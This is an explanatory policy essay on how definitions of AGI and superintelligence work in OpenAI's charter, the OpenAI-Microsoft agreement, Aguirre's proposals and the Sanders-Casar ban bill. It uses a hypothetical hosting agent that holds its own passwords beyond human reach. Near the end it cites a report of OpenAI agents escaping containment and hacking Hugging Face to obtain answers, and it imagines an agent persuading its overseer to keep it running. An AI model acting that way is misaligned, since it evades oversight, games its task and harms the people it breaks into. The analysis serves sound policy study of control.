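The newest proposal, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), replaces AGI as the goal. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans aren't general. Magnus Carlsen, for example, seems brilliant at chess only compared with other people, since an ordinary computer can easily beat him. They reject Hendrycks and colleagues' definition as inconsistent because it calls human-level ability "general". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that a human brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory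 and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little time, memory or data.

The proposed goal of *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* is AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. Progress would be measured by how fast a system learns new tasks. This avoids arguments about whether humans are general, but somebody still has to decide which tasks are important. Like the ability scores, learning speed also doesn't measure autonomy, so two systems could learn equally fast while one waited for questions and the other ran a company.

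Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system can't be good at everything, citing the "No Free Lunch" theorem. The theorem concerns performance averaged over all possible problems, including countless random ones that nobody will ever face. It doesn't rule out a single system doing well at most of the work people care about.

### Why planners might keep a threshold

Morris and colleagues took their levels from the ones engineers use for self-driving cars. Those levels are crude, but they let regulators and manufacturers discuss the same thing. A fixed threshold for AI would also help people who plan years ahead. Suppose a government asks forecasters every January when Competent AGI will arrive, and their median answer moves from 2035 to 2030. If the definition has stayed the same, the government has a reason to bring forward its plans for retraining workers. Otherwise, it can't tell whether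 the forecast changed because of progress in AI or because of the new definition.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns decision-makers that AGI is a family of concepts with different strategic implications, and that much apparent disagreement about dates comes from differing definitions. It still uses the term, which it defines mainly as human-level general capability.

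Ability scores are enough for some plans. Cheap AI that matches most office workers would affect jobs and education even if it did nothing without instructions. But no ability score shows which systems have money or can change their own code, or how quickly someone could stop them, and planning against loss of control requires that information.

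## Rules that take effect when a system counts as AGI or superintelligence

Gaps in a definition of AGI matter more when the definition is part of a promise, a contract or a law, because someone may have to stop work, give up revenue or go to prison if a system meets it.

Two hypothetical systems help compare these rules. The *forecaster* predicts epidemics, elections, bond prices and the results of laboratory experiments far better than any person. It outputs probabilities and has no memory, money or internet connection. The *hosting agent* runs a small web-hosting business without a supervisor, and nobody else has the passwords. It finds customers, pays its electricity bill, owns its servers and hires technicians to repair them. It does most of this worse than a skilled person, but it makes a profit. It isn't self-sufficient, because it buys power and spare parts from people.

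### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's charter counts systems as AGI if they are highly autonomous and do most economically valuable work better than people. In it, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development could become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

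OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the promise as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. But the charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI itself would have to decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to building AGI.

OpenAI would also have to decide what "success" means. Suppose there is a 60% chance that somebody builds AGI within two years, and three companies are equally likely to be first. Each has a 20% chance of being first. If success means being first, no company meets the trigger, even though this is the kind of race that worried OpenAI. All three might meet it if success means building AGI at all, and OpenAI would have to choose which rival to help.

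"Most economically valuable work" is also ambiguous, because automation changes what work is worth. Suppose AI becomes better than people at jobs that now account for 60% of the value of all work, and competition then cuts the price of those jobs by 99%. If people still want the same amount of everything, those jobs would then make up only about 1.5% of the total value. The AI would outperform humans at most economically valuable work only if that work were valued at the old prices. The definition therefore needs a base year for prices, which the charter doesn't give.

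Neither imagined system is AGI under the charter. The hosting agent isn't good enough at most work, and excluding it seems reasonable because companies would have little reason to race dangerously to build a mediocre web host. The forecaster fails because it isn't autonomous. Excluding it fits the charter's purpose badly, since companies could race just as carelessly to build it as they could to build an autonomous system, and the winner could turn it into an agent with a short program.

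OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* states the same mission but describes AGI as AI systems "that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning autonomy. The forecaster might fit this description. A rival close to building it could therefore trigger the promise under this description but not under the company's other one.

The promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing may no longer matter much. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles. Heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes them as increasingly about the present rather than a future AGI. Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026) counts two mentions of AGI in the principles, compared with 12 in the charter, and finds no promise to stop competing. The charter on OpenAI's website still included the promise in June, so it is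 unclear whether the company considers itself bound by it.

### Who declares AGI: the Microsoft agreement

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early investor, licensed only technology developed before OpenAI reached AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened. The arrangement was supposed to keep AGI under the control of a nonprofit with a duty to humanity. It also allowed OpenAI to end much of Microsoft's benefit from the agreement by declaring that it had reached AGI, even though the meaning of the term was disputed.

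In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on a financial test for AGI in 2023. OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The forecaster might pass this test by selling advice to bond traders, without ever acting for itself, but the hosting agent would never pass. The test would be absurd as a measure of safety, but it suits a contract about money because the parties can use financial figures to argue about whether it has been met.

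In October 2025 the companies changed the terms so that an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end when the panel confirms AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first. OpenAI continues to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirms AGI. Requiring the panel's review dealt with the board's conflict of interest, but the announcement gave no test for the panel to apply.

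In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft largely stopped using the concept of AGI in their agreement. Under the new terms, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, up to a fixed total. A date is easy to check and was good enough for dividing revenue, but it wouldn't be good enough for a safety rule, because a dangerous system might arrive before or after it.

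### Aguirre's three properties

In his 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, accepts that AI can be enormously beneficial. But he considers one combination of properties dangerous: high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth and adaptability), and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He argues that nobody should build a system with all three until its developers can guarantee that it is secure.

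A system with only one of the three properties is usually manageable. A program that bids in online auctions acts by itself but can do little besides bid, and a chess program is highly capable only in a field where it can't hurt anyone. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and Aguirre would regulate them more strictly without banning them. A system with all three can decide what to do, do it well and carry on when circumstances change, which is roughly what makes people hard to control. Aguirre's alternative is *Tool AI*, which *Keep The Future Human* describes as a tool people can control rather than a rival or replacement they can't. He thinks it could provide almost everything people want from AGI.

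Each property comes in degrees, so someone has to judge what counts as "high". Aguirre therefore adds limits that need less judgement. Developers could use at most 10²⁷ operations to train a system and at most 10²⁰ operations a second to run it. Governments would track large amounts of computing power to enforce these limits. He also proposes strict legal liability for developers whose systems combine the three properties, and safety standards that get stricter as risk increases.

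The forecaster has generality and intelligence but not autonomy, so Aguirre would allow it under supervision, provided its developers stayed within the computing limits. This fits his reasoning well while the forecaster remains a tool. If a customer connects it to a bank account and a program that acts on its predictions, the new system has all three properties without any retraining, and an inspector who had approved the forecaster would need to review the new system.

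The hosting agent has high autonomy but only moderate generality and intelligence, so the strictest rules probably wouldn't apply to it. Aguirre could fairly answer that people are still smarter than the agent, and that a court could order the electricity company to cut its power. That is a good answer for one small business, but it is less reassuring for 50,000 of them in 80 countries, because a system can be hard to remove without being intelligent. Landry and Ellen also argue that the threat from self-sufficient machinery doesn't depend on its intelligence.

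### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much harsher proposal in the US Congress in September 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, gives the proposal's purpose as stopping "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". The proposal has not become law.

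*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent systems. A system would count as superintelligent if it beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or take away its power. Developers would also have to pause their work on advanced AI, which its summary defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

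*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, proposed to ban AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Within three weeks the wording had changed, and the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most" domains. The early version arguably bans an AI that equals people at 45 out of 100 kinds of mental work and does worse at the rest, but the later version doesn't.

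President Trump had given "superintelligence" a third meaning. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Trump told the United Nations the day before the bill's introduction that the United States would encourage superintelligence. He also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. Under that usage, the term covers any AI system, including a spam filter. A statute can avoid this confusion by defining its own terms, but a voter who hears one politician promise to ban superintelligence and another promise to encourage it may not realise that they are talking about different things.

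It is unclear whether the forecaster would be superintelligent under the bill, because the condition about beating people in most "domains" could refer to subjects or to kinds of mental work. The forecaster beats people in most subjects, such as medicine and finance, but it may fail in most kinds of mental work, such as writing, negotiating and designing. It doesn't meet the condition about disempowering humanity, because it can't carry out a plan. The hosting agent meets neither condition.

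### Would the bill ban today's AI?

The bill also bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has any one of six "precursor" traits, a much broader category. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first on the list is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Stan reports that the bill's summary also mentions a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign, and Casar has said the bill would halt AI that can develop biochemical weapons.

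Reason objects that this would outlaw the leading companies' current models. The best evidence for this objection is the sponsors' own press release, which says that AI models can already hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) provides independent evidence of the hacking, describing how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into the AI firm Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment.

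The objection about research depends on what "automate" means. If it means doing the whole job without people, current models don't qualify, because OpenAI's agents still fail at most research tasks that would take a person a few hours. If doing part of the job is enough, current models qualify, and perhaps a decades-old program that tries different settings overnight does too. "Greatly accelerate" is also unclear, and Reason acknowledges that people could argue over whether the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic meets that standard.

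Casar told reporters that the bill was aimed at recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams describes as happening without human input. The bill's first precursor trait is broader. A laboratory whose staff work twice as fast with AI might still break the law, even if they approve every experiment. According to Reason, the bill uses "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement in the next Congress, and its drafters will have to decide whether the term covers research with human input.

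Reason's objection seems right about the bill's text, whatever one thinks of its aim, because the ban on precursors would outlast the temporary pause on today's most advanced work. If current models have a precursor trait, they would still be illegal after the new department had written its rules, leaving little advanced AI for it to charter. The sponsors might reply that they do want to stop today's most advanced work, since they propose to pause it. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) also reports support from individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, one of whom thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path.

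The forecaster would very probably be illegal too, because it would greatly accelerate AI research. A laboratory could ask it which of 200 training methods would work best and skip the other 199 experiments. The hosting agent would be legal unless it could hack or rewrite its own functions.

| Rule | Forecaster | Hosting agent |
|---|---|---|
| AGI under OpenAI's charter | Not covered; it has no autonomy | Not covered; people do most work better |
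| The reported $100 billion profit test | Possibly covered | Not covered |
| Aguirre's three properties | Allowed as a tool, with supervision | Probably outside the strictest rules |
| Superintelligence under the bill | Depends on what a "domain" is | Not covered |
| Precursor traits under the bill | Very probably covered | Not covered unless it can hack or change itself |
| Pause at 10²⁵ operations | Covered if training used that much | Covered if training used that much |

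The bill is meant to stop machines humans can't control, and banning the forecaster while allowing the hosting agent does nearly the opposite. The forecaster's owner can unplug it at any time, while the hosting agent pays its own expenses and keeps the passwords. The sponsors could still defend banning the forecaster because of what other people might build with it. The bill does leave a gap by not covering the hosting agent, though perhaps a tolerable one while such agents are few and not very capable.

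### Danger that an inspector can measure

The bill defines superintelligence, although Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, complains that there is no technical, scientific or legal definition for deciding when a model has become superintelligent. But the bill includes no test, and the most important part of its definition, the ability to disempower humanity, is the hardest to test. The sponsors fear this ability most, but an inspector can't check for it by having a system try to disempower people.

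Raus would rather enforce existing laws against fraud, hacking and theft, which apply to conduct that investigators can establish afterwards. This approach is sensible for ordinary crimes, such as the hosting agent cheating its customers. It fails for the disaster the bill is meant to prevent, because nobody would be left in a position to prosecute.

Computing power is much easier to check in advance. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second. Together they would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days and Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ in almost eight years. An inspector can count the chips and read the electricity meter before training ends, without knowing anything about the model's abilities.

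But the number of operations is only loosely connected with danger. Engineers could build the forecaster and the hosting agent from the same trained model, and the two would then have identical training totals. The connection also weakens as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, in two years a company could match today's 10²⁵-operation model with 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations and stay well below the bill's limit. Lowering the limit would keep up with this, but it would also bring more harmless systems under the bill.

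The precursor traits are a compromise between the two. Testers can check whether a model hacks into a computer in a laboratory, and hacking is obviously connected to escaping control. But the traits are broad, because many systems that can hack will never threaten humanity. Reason criticizes this breadth, which results partly from choosing traits that can be tested.

A rule can cover more systems when the consequences of being covered are mild. For example, if five of 500 systems are dangerous, a test that identifies 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the others will flag about 54 systems. About 50 of those will be harmless, and the test will miss one dangerous system. If a flag leads to a month of closer examination, the test may be worth using. It is a very poor basis for a prison sentence of up to 20 years or for the "corporate death penalty" that the sponsors propose for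 companies.

Developers also can't be sure which traits a model will have until they have trained it. Under a ban on developing or possessing a system with a precursor trait, a company that tests its new model honestly may discover that it has already broken the law, which gives it a reason not to test. The bill reduces this incentive by punishing reckless violations as well as intentional ones, since a court might well find it reckless to skip the tests. Reason criticizes the reckless standard, but without it, a company would have a strong defence if it didn't know its model had the trait. It would probably work better to give companies a period in which they could report a trait and remove it without penalty.

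An inspection before release can't settle how autonomous a system will be, because people can change that in an afternoon. A regulator could instead give the operator a continuing duty, such as ensuring that a named person always holds the passwords and can cut the power. An inspector could check this in an hour by asking that person to log in and shut the system down. The hosting agent would fail this check and the forecaster would pass. A very capable agent that was good at persuading the named person to leave it running would also pass.
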